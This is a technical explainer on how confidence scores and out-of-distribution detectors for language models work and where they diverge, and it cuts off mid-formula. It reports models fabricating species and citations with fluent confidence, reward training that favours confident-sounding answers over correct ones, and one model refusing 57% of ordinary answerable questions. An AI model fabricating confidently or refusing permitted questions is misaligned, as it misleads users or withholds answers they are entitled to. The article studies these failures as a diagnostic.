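# Uncertainty estimation and out-of-distribution detection in language models: what each measures and where they differ

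## The two questions and the terms needed to ask them

Uncertainty estimation and out-of-distribution detection are two ways of judging when to rely on a machine-learning model. Uncertainty estimation gives each answer a score meant to predict whether the answer is right. Out-of-distribution detection gives each input a score for how much it differs from some reference data, usually the model's training data. Engineers apply both to large language models, the systems behind chatbots, often to decide when a system should withhold an answer or pass the case to a person. The two scores can lead to different decisions about the same exchange because they measure different things.

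*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for fabricated answers, mixed the words of real species names into new ones, checked a taxonomic database to confirm that no such species existed, and asked 13 models about them. Asked about the invented *Koponeniella brandegeei*, a Claude model replied that it was a species of the genus *Koponeniella*, "a flowering plant native to Mexico", and that it could confidently provide little more. The 13 models, all from 2024, treated between 11% and 95% of the invented animals, plants, bacteria and medicines as real, depending on the model.

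Newer systems do better on some tests of this kind. In *Assessing LLM Knowledge Calibration for Microbial Taxonomy*, Münch, Safaei and colleagues asked 57 models about 200 invented bacterial names. Frontier systems answered with a claim of moderate or extensive knowledge in under 1% of prompts, while the weakest models did so in about 65%. But *Refusing the Impossible* (2026), a benchmark of programming requests that involve impossible or non-existent things, found that confident fabrication was the most common behaviour of every model tested, including invented version numbers and quotations from vendor manuals.

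Bang and colleagues recorded only the model's wording, and fluent wording does not prove that the model assigned its words a high probability. Mason and Anand (2026), in *Epistemic Observability in Language Models*, measured the probabilities in a small experiment with four open models of 4 to 8 billion parameters, 100 answerable questions and 100 unanswerable ones. The models generally spread their probability more widely when they fabricated, except that they produced invented citations with more certainty than real ones. Mason and Anand attribute this exception to the format of a citation being easy to continue, while the details of a real one are hard to recall.

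We can ask two questions about any such exchange: is the answer likely to be right, and is the input like the data the model was trained on?

### From text to probabilities

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. It turns the tokens of the input into vectors, which are lists of numbers, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a new vector for every token, and these vectors are the model's hidden states. From the final hidden state the model computes one number, a logit, for each token in its vocabulary. The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities that sum to one:

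p(k) = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

Here z_k is the logit of token k, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The system picks a token, either the most probable one or one sampled according to the probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats. Each probability is therefore conditional on the tokens before it, as *Certain but not Probable?* (2025) explains. After "a flowering plant native to", the probability of "Mexico" is the probability that the text continues this way given all the preceding text, including the invented name, and not the probability that the plant grows in Mexico.

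Because of the exponential, modest differences between logits become large differences between probabilities. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 give probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9%, and raising the first logit to 4 raises its probability to 94%. The probabilities must also sum to one. *Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2024) describes a program that reads handwritten zip codes and is given a page with a squashed bug on it. The program has no option for "none of the above", so it must divide 100% among the ten digits. A language model is less constrained because its vocabulary contains the words for "I know of no such plant", though whether those words are a probable continuation depends on its training.

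A confidence score summarizes the model's output probabilities, or the agreement among several sampled answers, as a single number. An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector instead scores the input, often using the model's hidden states, regardless of what the model answers.

### Calibration and ranking

A model is calibrated when its stated confidence matches the share of its answers that are right. Rudner and Toner give the example of a system that examines retinal scans. Among the scans to which it gives an 80% chance of disease, eight in ten should show disease. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) applies the idea to text generators, whose probabilities, if calibrated, can serve as accurate confidences in their own predictions. Calibration is an average over a particular collection of cases, so a model can be calibrated on one collection but not on another. Rudner and Toner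 point out that a model calibrated in the laboratory is not guaranteed to stay calibrated on data that differ meaningfully from its training data.

The usual measure of how well a score separates two groups is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case has a higher score than a randomly chosen negative case. Random scores give an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.0. AUROC has an advantage over accuracy when one group is rare. If 98 of 100 answers are right, a detector that never flags an answer as wrong is 98% accurate even though it catches no errors, and its AUROC is 0.5.

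A value below 0.5 means that the score ranks cases in the wrong order more often than the right one. In Mason and Anand's experiment, the entropy of the token probabilities, a measure of how widely they spread, reached 0.757 as a sign of fabrication. The confidence that models stated when asked scored only 0.28 to 0.36 as a sign of accuracy, because it was highest for plausible fabrications. A model's stated confidence is therefore a separate measurement from its probabilities, and "confidence score" here refers only to numbers computed from the probabilities or from sampled answers.

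Good calibration does not imply good ranking. A model that puts 70% on every answer and is right 70% of the time has perfect calibration but an AUROC of 0.5, because it gives every answer the same score. An AUROC is also hard to interpret without knowing which cases count as positive. These are either right or wrong answers when the question is about correctness, and inputs from outside the reference data when it is about familiarity. A score can reach an AUROC of 0.9 on one of these tasks and be almost uninformative on the other.

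### Familiar, unfamiliar, confident, unsure

Inputs can depart from the training data in two ways. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) defines a covariate shift as a change in style or source that leaves the right answer unchanged, such as a change from handwriting to type. In a semantic shift, the content is of a new kind and the model has no right answer to give, as when a classifier whose only labels are cat and dog receives a picture of an aeroplane. For a language model trained on textbooks, a question about aspirin in text-message slang is a covariate shift, and a question about an invented drug is a semantic shift. New content also appears in the world after a large language model's knowledge cut-off date, which *A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Detection in NLP* (Lang, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) gives as a reason why detection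 still matters for these models.

Familiarity and confidence vary separately, which gives four combinations. The examples in the table are illustrations.

| | Confident: one answer takes most of the probability | Unsure: the probability spreads over several answers |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar input | "What is the capital of France?" The model answers Paris. | "Where is Cambridge?" The answers divide between England and Massachusetts. |
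| Unfamiliar input | A request for the details of a paper that does not exist. The model gives a fluent, invented citation. | "Who founded this bookshop?", about a shop that does not exist. Ten sampled answers give ten different names. |

The Cambridge question is ambiguous, and more training data would not settle which city the user meant. A low confidence score is therefore correct, but an OOD detector should not flag the question. Varied answers also do not always indicate a problem. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) sampled 200 answers to each question, on the expectation that answers would vary most where the model lacked the knowledge. On a test of programming problems, variation became a less reliable sign of missing knowledge as the models grew larger, because larger models often wrote several different correct programs.

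In the bookshop example, either score would flag a problem. The invented citation is the dangerous case because a rule that withholds low-confidence answers would let it through, and its wording gives the reader no warning. Detecting it therefore requires a signal other than the model's confidence. Li and colleagues describe the general confusion as one between label uncertainty, which concerns the choice among known answers, and OOD uncertainty, which concerns whether the input belongs with the training data. Their cat-and-dog classifier may well label the aeroplane with high confidence if the picture shares some feature that separates cats from dogs.

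The wording of a question can matter as much as its subject. For *PhantomBench*, Jung and Gonen (2026) made up more than 60,000 names of non-existent things and tested six widely used open models on the full set. The models wrongly treated the thing as real 16.2% of the time when asked whether it exists, and 33.4% of the time when asked what it means. The second question presupposes that the thing is real, and the models often accepted that premise.

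The table does not cover whether the answer is correct. A model can answer a familiar question confidently and still be wrong. Bang and colleagues note that many errors on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, come from falsehoods that people wrote down and models learned. A model can also answer correctly when the input is unfamiliar. Under a covariate shift, the right answer stays the same, and the field of domain generalisation tries to make models find it. Even a question about an invented species has a correct reply, which is that the model knows of no such species.

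That reply is weaker evidence of self-knowledge than it seems. Llama-3.1-405B, the largest open model in the HalluLens tests, treated only 11% of the mixed names as real, but it also refused 57% of ordinary questions whose answers were in Wikipedia. Mistral-Nemo refused 1% of those questions and treated 91% of the mixed names as real. Similarly, Jung and Gonen found that the models that abstained most on invented concepts also abstained relatively often on existing ones. A model can therefore do well on invented names simply because it refuses often, so a test of whether it can tell familiar from unfamiliar input needs questions about both real and invented things.

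### One score for both questions

In an early deep learning paper, *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) treated the two questions as related problems: predicting whether a classifier will get an example wrong, and detecting whether an example comes from a different distribution than the training data. They proposed the same score for both, the maximum softmax probability, which is the probability that the classifier gives to its top label. A low score is evidence of an error or an unfamiliar input.

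Hendrycks and Gimpel concluded that a softmax probability is misleading in isolation but useful when compared with the probabilities of ordinary examples. When they fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, the average probability of the predicted digit was 91%. Real digits usually scored higher still, so the score separated them from noise with an AUROC of 0.90. It separated the same classifier's correct predictions from its errors with an AUROC of 0.97.

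Their results on language show that a score can do much better at one task than the other. They trained a program on the *Wall Street Journal* to label each word as a noun, a verb and so on. The maximum softmax probability detected the program's errors with an AUROC of 0.96. It detected unfamiliar text with an AUROC of 0.80 for tweets and 0.61 for weblogs, where the average probability was 93%. Hendrycks and Gimpel remarked that the weblogs were unusually close to the training text. The correct label for a word also doesn't depend on whether the text is a weblog or a news article, so this is a covariate shift, and much of that high confidence may have been justified. A score can predict errors well here because it doesn't respond to the change of source, but a detector of unfamiliar text has to respond to that change.

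The classifier models p(y | x), the probability of a label y given an input x, whereas familiarity concerns p(x), the probability of the input itself under the reference data. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits Hendrycks and Gimpel with coining the term "out-of-distribution detection" and with showing that a model of p(y | x) can be useful for it, so a model of p(x) is not necessary. Li and colleagues reject the rationale for using p(y | x) this way, but they found in 2025 that simple scores derived from it tend to match the best methods on standard benchmarks.

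### Out of which distribution?

An input is out-of-distribution (OOD) only relative to some reference data, so a claim that an input is OOD has no definite meaning until someone names the data. For example, tweets were outside the training distribution of the newspaper program, but they were inside that of a second program, which Hendrycks and Gimpel trained on tweets.

Jung and Gonen's benchmark counts a concept as non-existent if its name has no exact match, in any of four capitalization patterns, in Dolma, a public collection of more than 2.3 trillion tokens. They tested OLMo-7B, which was trained on Dolma, so a name missing from Dolma is also missing from that model's training data. They also tested Google's Gemini models, but outsiders cannot search those models' training data, so Dolma can only stand in for it. This problem is common with general-purpose models.

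Whether a term counts as new depends on the method of comparison as well as the data. One of their invented terms is "entermolecule chemistry". The phrase does not appear in Dolma, but "chemistry" is an ordinary word and "entermolecule" combines "enteric" and "macromolecule". An exact search therefore classifies the term as new, but a detector that compares hidden states could place a question about it close to many real questions about chemistry.

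## How token-level confidence is computed and what it measures

An answer usually contains several tokens, so computing a confidence score means combining their probabilities into one number. Some ways of combining them produce scores that depend on the answer's length or wording as much as on uncertainty about the facts.

### Scores from a single answer

The simplest token-level score is the probability of the token that the system wrote. Token entropy uses the whole distribution at that step instead:

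H = −Σ_k p(k) ln p(k)

The entropy is 0 when one token has all the probability and rises as the probability spreads over more tokens. It is measured in nats when computed with natural logarithms. The probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9% from the earlier softmax example have an entropy of 0.83 nats. When the first logit rises from 2 to 4, the entropy falls to 0.27 nats.

For a whole answer, the natural quantity is the sequence probability, which is the product of the token probabilities:

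P(y | x) = Π_t p(y_t | x, y_1, …, y_{t−1})

Here x is the input and y_1, y_2 and so on are the tokens of the answer. If a three-token answer has token probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8, its sequence probability is 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.36. This is the chance that the model would write these tokens in this order when sampling from its own distribution.

The product shrinks with every token. An answer of 30 tokens at 0.9 each has a sequence probability of only 0.04, even though the model was fairly sure at every step. Perplexity removes this effect by averaging the logarithms over the number of tokens T:

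perplexity = exp(−(1/T) Σ_t ln p(y_t | x, y_1, …, y_{t−1}))

In the three-token example the logarithms are −0.105, −0.693 and −0.223. Their average is −0.341, so the perplexity is exp(0.341), or about 1.41. Perplexity is 1 when the model gave every token a probability of 1, and 2 when its average uncertainty was the same as if it had chosen between two equally likely tokens each time. The 30-token answer has a perplexity of 1.11, so it counts as more confident than the three-token one, although its sequence probability is far lower. *A Survey of Uncertainty Estimation Methods on Large Language Models* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses "perplexity" for the average negative log-probability, without the exponential. Both versions put answers in the same order but need different thresholds.

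Averaging over tokens can also hide a low probability on the token that matters most. Suppose that in a ten-token answer, nine tokens have a probability of 0.99 and the tenth, the surname that the user asked for, has 0.2. The answer's perplexity is 1.19, the same as if all ten tokens had a probability of 0.84. One remedy is to score only the tokens that make up a particular claim. The software behind a large comparison by Vashurin, Fadeeva and colleagues, *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph* (2025), offers this option. But even these scores can mislead, because each token's probability is conditional on the text before it. Once a model has written the wrong birthplace, details that fit that birthplace can have high probabilities.

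### Many wordings, one answer

A low sequence probability can also mean that there are many good ways to say the same thing. Suppose a model gives 40% to "Paris", 30% to "It's Paris" and 30% to "France's capital is Paris". The entropy over these three sentences is 1.09 nats, close to the maximum for three options, even though they all give the same answer.

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, published in *Nature*, addressed this by computing the entropy over meanings. Their method samples several answers to the same question, ten in most of their tests. A second model then compares the answers in pairs and puts two of them in the same group if each entails the other. The entropy is taken over the groups:

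SE = −Σ_C p(C) ln p(C)

The probability p(C) of a group comes from the sequence probabilities of the answers in it. If those are unavailable, p(C) can be the share of samples that fall in the group. If seven of ten sampled answers mean one thing and three mean another, the semantic entropy is −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.3 ln 0.3) = 0.61 nats. The wording of the seven answers doesn't affect this value. If all ten answers have the same meaning, the semantic entropy is 0, even if all ten are wrong.

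Farquhar and colleagues aimed to detect errors they call confabulations, which are wrong answers that change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. For example, when asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, a model sometimes gave the correct protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes gave G12D. They explicitly distinguished confabulations from cases in which a model has learned a common misconception and repeats it every time.

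The grouping step can also go wrong. When Llama 2 Chat 70B answered a question about the launch of a television service, some samples gave the full date, 1 October 1998, and others gave only the year. These may count as the same answer, depending on why someone asked, but the procedure put them in different groups and so measured uncertainty about an answer that was right.

Long answers are first split into separate claims, because two biographies of the same person can differ just by covering different facts. Farquhar and colleagues split 21 biographies written by GPT-4 into 150 factual claims, had a model write questions that each claim would answer, and sampled new answers to those questions. For each claim, they averaged the semantic entropy of the answers across its questions.

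Other methods measure the similarity between every pair of sampled answers instead of explicitly grouping them. The degree score depends on how similar each answer is to the rest of the sample. The eigenvalue score treats the answers as points in a network, with stronger links between more similar answers, and estimates how many separate clusters the network contains. If the answers have two perfectly distinct meanings, the eigenvalue score is 2 whether they split seven to three or five to five, whereas semantic entropy is 0.61 for the first split and 0.69 for the second.

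### Asking the model about its own answer

P(True) works differently. After the model has answered, a new prompt shows it the question together with its answer and asks whether the answer is true or false. The score is the probability of the token "True", usually as a share of the two options:

P(True) = p("True") / (p("True") + p("False"))

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* introduced this score. Because it concerns a one-word verdict, it no longer depends on how many ways the original answer could be phrased. Ou, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *The Origins of Stochasticity*, object that the score mixes uncertainty from producing the answer with uncertainty from judging it. A model that judges badly can therefore give a low score to an answer it produced reliably.

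P(True) is read from output probabilities and stated confidence from the model's words, but the two may draw on similar information. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (2026) traced stated confidence through the layers of Google's Gemma 3 27B and two other open models. The models gathered the relevant information from the answer's tokens and stored it at the position just after the answer, before they were asked about confidence. That information explained much of the variation in stated confidence that token probabilities did not, so stated confidence reflects more than the answer's fluency.

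### What a provider's interface allows

Anyone who runs an open model can compute all of these scores. For a model behind a company's API, the available scores depend on what the company returns, which changes over time. OpenAI returned no probabilities for GPT-4 when Farquhar and colleagues ran their experiments, so they used the version of semantic entropy that needs only the text of the answers. OpenAI had begun to return probabilities by the time they published in 2024. In *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness* (2024), Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh obtained probabilities but not logits for GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026) computes P(True) by requesting the log-probabilities of the 20 most likely tokens and looking up the one for "True".

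A list of 20 tokens is enough for P(True), and the log-probabilities of the generated tokens are enough for sequence probability and perplexity. Exact token entropy needs probabilities for the whole vocabulary. If an interface returns only text, a user can still sample repeatedly, but must pay for each sample. *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) describes a sampling-based variant of P(True) that repeats the true-or-false question and counts how often the model replies "True".

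The remaining option is to ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, 2026) did this with 15 frontier models and 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions, some of which nobody could answer from knowledge. It used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best (lowest) score, 0.103. Several models with reasonable accuracy did worse than a baseline of calibrated random guessing, and the most accurate model was not the best calibrated. Outsiders can often run only this kind of test, but the results don't carry over to the same models' token probabilities.

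### How well the scores predict correctness

On ordinary questions, most of these scores help predict whether an answer is right. Farquhar and colleagues compared them on 30 combinations of models and tasks, covering trivia, general knowledge, biomedicine, real search queries and arithmetic word problems. The models were versions of Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Semantic entropy predicted errors with an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy over exact wordings and 0.698 for P(True). Grouping answers by meaning therefore improved error prediction substantially for answers of about a sentence.

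Multiple-choice questions avoid the problem of wording because the answer is a single letter. Plaut and colleagues tested 14 chat models on five standard multiple-choice datasets and recorded the probability of the letter each model chose. The AUROC for predicting correctness from this probability ranged from 0.518 for Falcon 7B, close to chance, to 0.855 for GPT-4 Turbo. Models that answered more questions correctly tended to have higher AUROCs, with a correlation of 0.83. There were exceptions, such as Mixtral 8x7B, which answered more questions correctly than Llama 3 8B (69% versus 59%) but had a lower AUROC (0.616 versus 0.712).

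A confidence score like this can be used with very little labeled data. Plaut and colleagues gave models one point for each right answer, nothing for abstaining, and a penalty of one or two points for each wrong answer. They chose the abstention threshold using only 20 questions with known answers, and the models' point totals still rose substantially.

The best confidence score depends on the length of the answer. Vashurin and colleagues tested two open models without chat training, Mistral 7B and Stable LM 2 12B, on question answering, translation and summarization. They used the prediction rejection ratio, which measures how much the average quality of the remaining answers improves as the least confident ones are removed. The ratio is 1 for a perfect ordering and 0 for a random one.

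| Score | 1–2 characters | 25–85 characters | 139–210 characters | 211–1,000 characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | 0.71 | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| Perplexity | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.27 | 0.26 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.44 |
| Degree score | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.63 |
| P(True) | −0.05 | −0.23 | −0.16 | −0.03 |

Multiplying the token probabilities works better than sampling for the shortest answers and takes far less computation, but the scores that compare meanings do much better for long answers. The shortest outputs are mostly multiple-choice letters and the longest include worked mathematics, so length alone may not explain the whole difference. Vashurin and colleagues also complain that many studies omit sequence probability as a baseline and compare new methods with weaker ones.

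P(True) probably did poorly because of the models used. Vashurin and colleagues suggest that theirs were too small to evaluate their own answers, and Farquhar and colleagues found that P(True) improved with model size. But a score of this type can sometimes do well even with a small model. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) tested one on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. With Microsoft's small Phi-2 model, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.064 for this score and 0.134 for average token log-probability. With an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, the gaps were 0.339 and 0.383, so self-checking hardly helped.

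Results on hard factual questions conflict. Xia and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B on SimpleQA, a set of short questions chosen to be difficult for the models of 2024. Semantic entropy and similar scores did notably badly, while P(True) and stated confidence did best. Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, found the reverse with a 30-billion-parameter Qwen reasoning model. The share of 16 samples that agreed with an answer predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.825, compared with 0.559 for stated confidence and 0.596 for P(True), both of which were nearly always close to certainty. The two studies differ in the model, the sampling temperature and the treatment of refusals. Both also used the tested model as the judge in their evaluation, which may explain some of the disagreement.

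The broadest recent comparison, by Ou and colleagues, covers 21 methods. For answers without written reasoning, the degree and eigenvalue scores had the best average rank across measures of ranking, calibration and abstention, followed by plain sequence probability. The differences between methods were sometimes small. With the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on trivia questions, AUROC was 0.68 for sequence probability, 0.70 for semantic entropy and 0.71 for perplexity. The same model could barely do grade-school mathematics when it had to answer without showing any working, and 14 of the 16 scores had an AUROC below 0.5 on that task.

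### What post-training does to calibration

These results all concern ranking. Calibration develops differently during training because pretraining encourages it and later stages do not.

In the first stage of training, a base model learns to predict the next token in a large body of text. The penalty for each prediction is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Suppose a context continues with "yes" in 70% of cases and with "no" in the rest. If the model gives "yes" a probability of p and "no" a probability of 1 − p, its average penalty is −0.7 ln p − 0.3 ln(1 − p), which is lowest at p = 0.7. The model therefore does best by matching the frequencies in the text, at least on text like its training data.

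Calibration on individual tokens does not guarantee calibration about the meaning of whole answers. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) gives a theory of why base models should still be calibrated about meaning, and tests it by grouping sampled answers by meaning. Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, including models with under a billion parameters.

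Developers then turn the base model into an assistant through post-training. They usually fine-tune it on example conversations and then use reinforcement learning, which makes answers that earn a high reward more probable. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward reflects which answers people prefer. Rewards of this sort change which probabilities are optimal. Suppose a model earns one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one, and "yes" is right 70% of the time. If the model answers "yes" with probability p and "no" otherwise, its expected reward is 0.7p + 0.3(1 − p), which is highest when p is 1. Such a reward therefore pushes the model towards certainty, though developers often limit this effect by penalizing the model for moving too far from its starting point.

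Measurements are mostly consistent with this account. According to Matta and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report found that RLHF had worsened the base model's calibration. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* compared the base version of Mistral 7B with a version fine-tuned on example conversations and a version further trained with direct preference optimization, which teaches a model from pairs of better and worse answers. It concluded that post-training can break calibration. Plaut and colleagues found that most of the 14 chat models they tested were overconfident, and that the more accurate models were not reliably better calibrated. The correlation between accuracy and calibration error was −0.21, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero with 14 models.

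Researchers have proposed several more specific causes. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) cites evidence that the reward models used in RLHF favour confident-sounding answers, whether or not they are correct. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) points to the conversational format, since chat models are more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer presented as the user's. Another cause it proposes is benchmarks that give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, so guessing can only raise a model's score. Post-training may also make a model more sensitive to phrasing. In *Mapping from Meaning* (2025), paraphrasing the questions accounted for a larger share of the variation in answers from the Llama 2 chat model than from the base model.

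*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* found that base models were calibrated on mathematics problems when they answered immediately, but miscalibrated when they wrote out their reasoning first. This may help explain why *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) found large calibration errors, above 0.3, on mathematical reasoning even before the last stage of training. That stage, reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, uses a program to check each answer, and it made the models even more overconfident. *Post-Training Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning from Self-Feedback* (2025), however, uses the model's own token-level confidence as the reward, and reports better calibration on mathematics and multiple-choice questions with no loss of accuracy.

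Poor calibration does much less harm to ranking. Plaut and colleagues give the example of a model whose probability is always 0.9 when it is right and 0.8 when it is wrong. These probabilities are badly calibrated, but a threshold of 0.85 separates right from wrong perfectly. If post-training only stretches the scale, a developer can correct it afterwards. Vashurin and colleagues do this by fitting a non-decreasing curve to data from questions with known answers, then using it to convert each raw score into the answer quality that usually goes with it. The converted scores keep the original order, so this method cannot fix a score that ranks answers badly.

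### Consistency or correctness?

None of the formulas above contains a term for whether the answer is true. Chen, Da and colleagues (2026) criticize the mainstream methods more generally on this point in *Position*, a paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning. They argue that these methods are forms of unsupervised clustering, which means they group outputs by similarity without any labels for right and wrong. Such methods can measure how consistent a model's answers are but not whether they are correct, so a model that repeats the same false answer gets a good score.

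The description clearly fits semantic entropy, which first sorts answers into groups, and it also fits the eigenvalue score, whose mathematics comes from a standard clustering technique. The case for P(True) is weaker. Chen and colleagues plot the hidden states of a Qwen model during the true-or-false question and show that high-scoring and low-scoring answers form separate clusters. But the model computes the logits of "True" and "False" directly from its final hidden state, so we would expect some separation of this kind in any model. The plot doesn't establish that P(True) measures consistency as repeated sampling does. A model could in principle give the same answer ten times and still assign a low probability to "True" when asked whether that answer is true.

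Chen and colleagues also argue that the scores are too unstable to rely on. Scores based on sampling depend on the number of samples, the rule for deciding that two answers mean the same, and the temperature, which controls how randomly tokens are chosen. As the temperature approaches zero, the samples become identical and the score can no longer distinguish between questions. They also compared the 10% of questions on a science test that each method rated most uncertain. Converted into shares, their figures give an overlap of about 24% between semantic entropy and the eigenvalue score, and about 15% between semantic entropy and P(True). Two random lists would overlap by 10%. This is good evidence that the methods are not interchangeable. It is hard to reconcile with the claim that they all measure the same thing, especially as the eigenvalue score overlapped more with P(True), at about 37%,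 than with semantic entropy.

Consistency among samples predicts correctness in practice. An AUROC of 0.79 comes from comparing scores with marked answers, and it could not arise if the two were unrelated. Chen and colleagues argue that easy cases dominate such averages. They prefer to fix the false-alarm rate at a very low level, such as flagging one correct answer in a thousand, and measure how many errors the score still catches. Semantic entropy cannot catch every error on such a test, because an error the model repeats in every sample scores 0, the same as a correct answer repeated in every sample, and no threshold can separate them.

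How much this matters depends on how many errors are repeated. Farquhar and colleagues infer that confabulations were a main category of error, because semantic entropy outperformed a method that can also detect other errors. That inference is indirect and rests on models released in 2023. Later models may make a different mix of errors.

A more philosophical defence is that an uncertainty score should measure what the model believes, so high confidence in a learned falsehood accurately reflects a faulty model. Chen and colleagues accept this as a research aim but not as a basis for safety, since a person deciding whether to act on an answer needs to know if it is right. The scores also may not measure coherent beliefs. Matta and colleagues compared two-step questions, such as where a film's director was born, with the second step alone, where the director is named. Anyone who gets the full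 question right must also get the second step right, so confidence in the second step should be at least as high. In 31% of cases, agreement among samples was lower on the easier question. Either the model's beliefs are inconsistent, or the frequency of an answer among samples is not the same as the model's belief in it.

Chen and colleagues explicitly exclude token entropy and perplexity from the clustering argument and dismiss them as weak on free-form text. The results for short answers suggest that they dismissed these scores too quickly. But being excluded from the argument doesn't make the scores any better at measuring whether an answer is true. If the training text repeats a falsehood often enough, the model will assign high probabilities to its tokens.

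The criticism is therefore right about what the scores compute, but it understates their value on ordinary questions. It matters most when someone trusts an answer because its semantic entropy is low. Other signals may help in some of those cases. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a mathematics question on which a small Qwen model's samples agreed on a wrong answer, even though the model's hidden state was close to a direction associated with uncertainty.

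All the remedies Chen and colleagues recommend use information from outside the model. One is to check individual claims against search engines and databases. Another is conformal prediction, which uses questions with known answers to decide how many candidate answers a system must list so that the right one is included, say, 90% of the time. If a confidence score is often high for false answers, the lists must be longer to reach 90%, which makes the problem visible. The guarantee is an average over questions drawn from the same source as the questions with known answers.

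## Why confidence scores presuppose familiar input

Like conformal prediction, every confidence score in the previous section depends on new questions resembling old ones. Each score starts from probabilities that a model learned from one body of text, and on input unlike that text, those probabilities can take almost any value. This happens partly because of the training loss and partly because of the softmax function.

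### What the training loss leaves open

Training adjusts a model's parameters, written θ, to minimize an average penalty:

L(θ) = E[−ln p_θ(y | x)]

For a language model, x is the text so far and y is the token that came next. The average E is over the training distribution, so each input counts in proportion to how often it occurs there, and an input that never occurs has no effect on the loss. Suppose two models give the same probabilities on all the training text, but on some other text one gives an answer 99% probability and the other gives it 50%. Their losses are equal, so minimizing the loss doesn't favor either one. The earlier argument that a base model does best by matching the frequencies in its training text therefore applies only to contexts that the text contains.

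The model still produces probabilities for every other input, and these depend on its architecture, starting parameters and the course of its training. Suppose a program tells cats from dogs by body weight alone, and its logit for "dog" exceeds its logit for "cat" by half a point for every kilogram above 10. A 10 kg animal gets a 50% probability of being a dog, and an 18 kg animal gets 98%. A 400 kg piano gets a probability so close to 1 that a computer rounds it to 1. The training data contained no pianos, so this confidence comes only from extending the trend among cats and dogs.

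*Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne, 2025) proves a general version of this point. Some networks that reach the lowest possible training loss produce arbitrarily large outputs on inputs outside the training data, so minimizing the loss does not by itself limit a network's outputs there.

For a language model, unfamiliarity is usually a matter of degree. Almost any long passage is new as a whole, but the model can handle it because parts of it resemble passages in the training text. The training loss constrains the model's probabilities less as similar passages become rarer. The probabilities on unfamiliar text may still be right, but the loss does not ensure that they are.

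### What the softmax discards

The softmax function adds two further problems. One is that it must divide 100% among the available options, as with the squashed bug that had to be a digit. The other is that it ignores the overall size of the logits. If we add the same constant c to every logit, the constant cancels:

exp(z_k + c) / Σ_j exp(z_j + c) = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

Softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. With two options, logits of 5 and 1 give the first a probability of 0.98, and so do logits of 105 and 101. If unfamiliar inputs tended to lower every logit by the same amount, the probabilities would not change. We also have little reason to expect such a tendency, because the loss depends on the logits only through the softmax, so adding the same amount to every logit leaves the loss unchanged even on the training data.

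*SHIFT-JEV* (Saeed, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested small language models that choose from a numbered list, and removed the correct option from some questions. A threshold on the maximum softmax probability, set to keep errors at or below 10%, withheld only about 35% of the answers to these questions. The remaining answers were all wrong, because no correct option was available. The result was nearly the same for Qwen models of 0.6 and 4 billion parameters.

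One remedy is to add the missing option. In another of their tests, half of the customer requests fitted none of the 15 categories, but the models could also choose "none of the above". They were right 68% and 87% of the time, only about 5 points below their accuracy on familiar tasks. Language models can probably use the extra option because it is part of their input text.

An image classifier has to learn a category for "everything else" from examples. Li and colleagues trained one to recognize keyboards and porcupines, using cups and skyscrapers as examples of everything else. It correctly put bottles and cans in that category because they resemble cups, but it failed on hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines.

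### Confidence far from the data

The piano example might seem to depend on an unusually crude program. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that a large class of neural networks behaves the same way. These networks alternate linear layers with the ReLU function, which leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones with zero. A network of this kind divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions with flat sides. Within each region its logits are a linear function of the input plus a constant:

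f(x) = Vx + a

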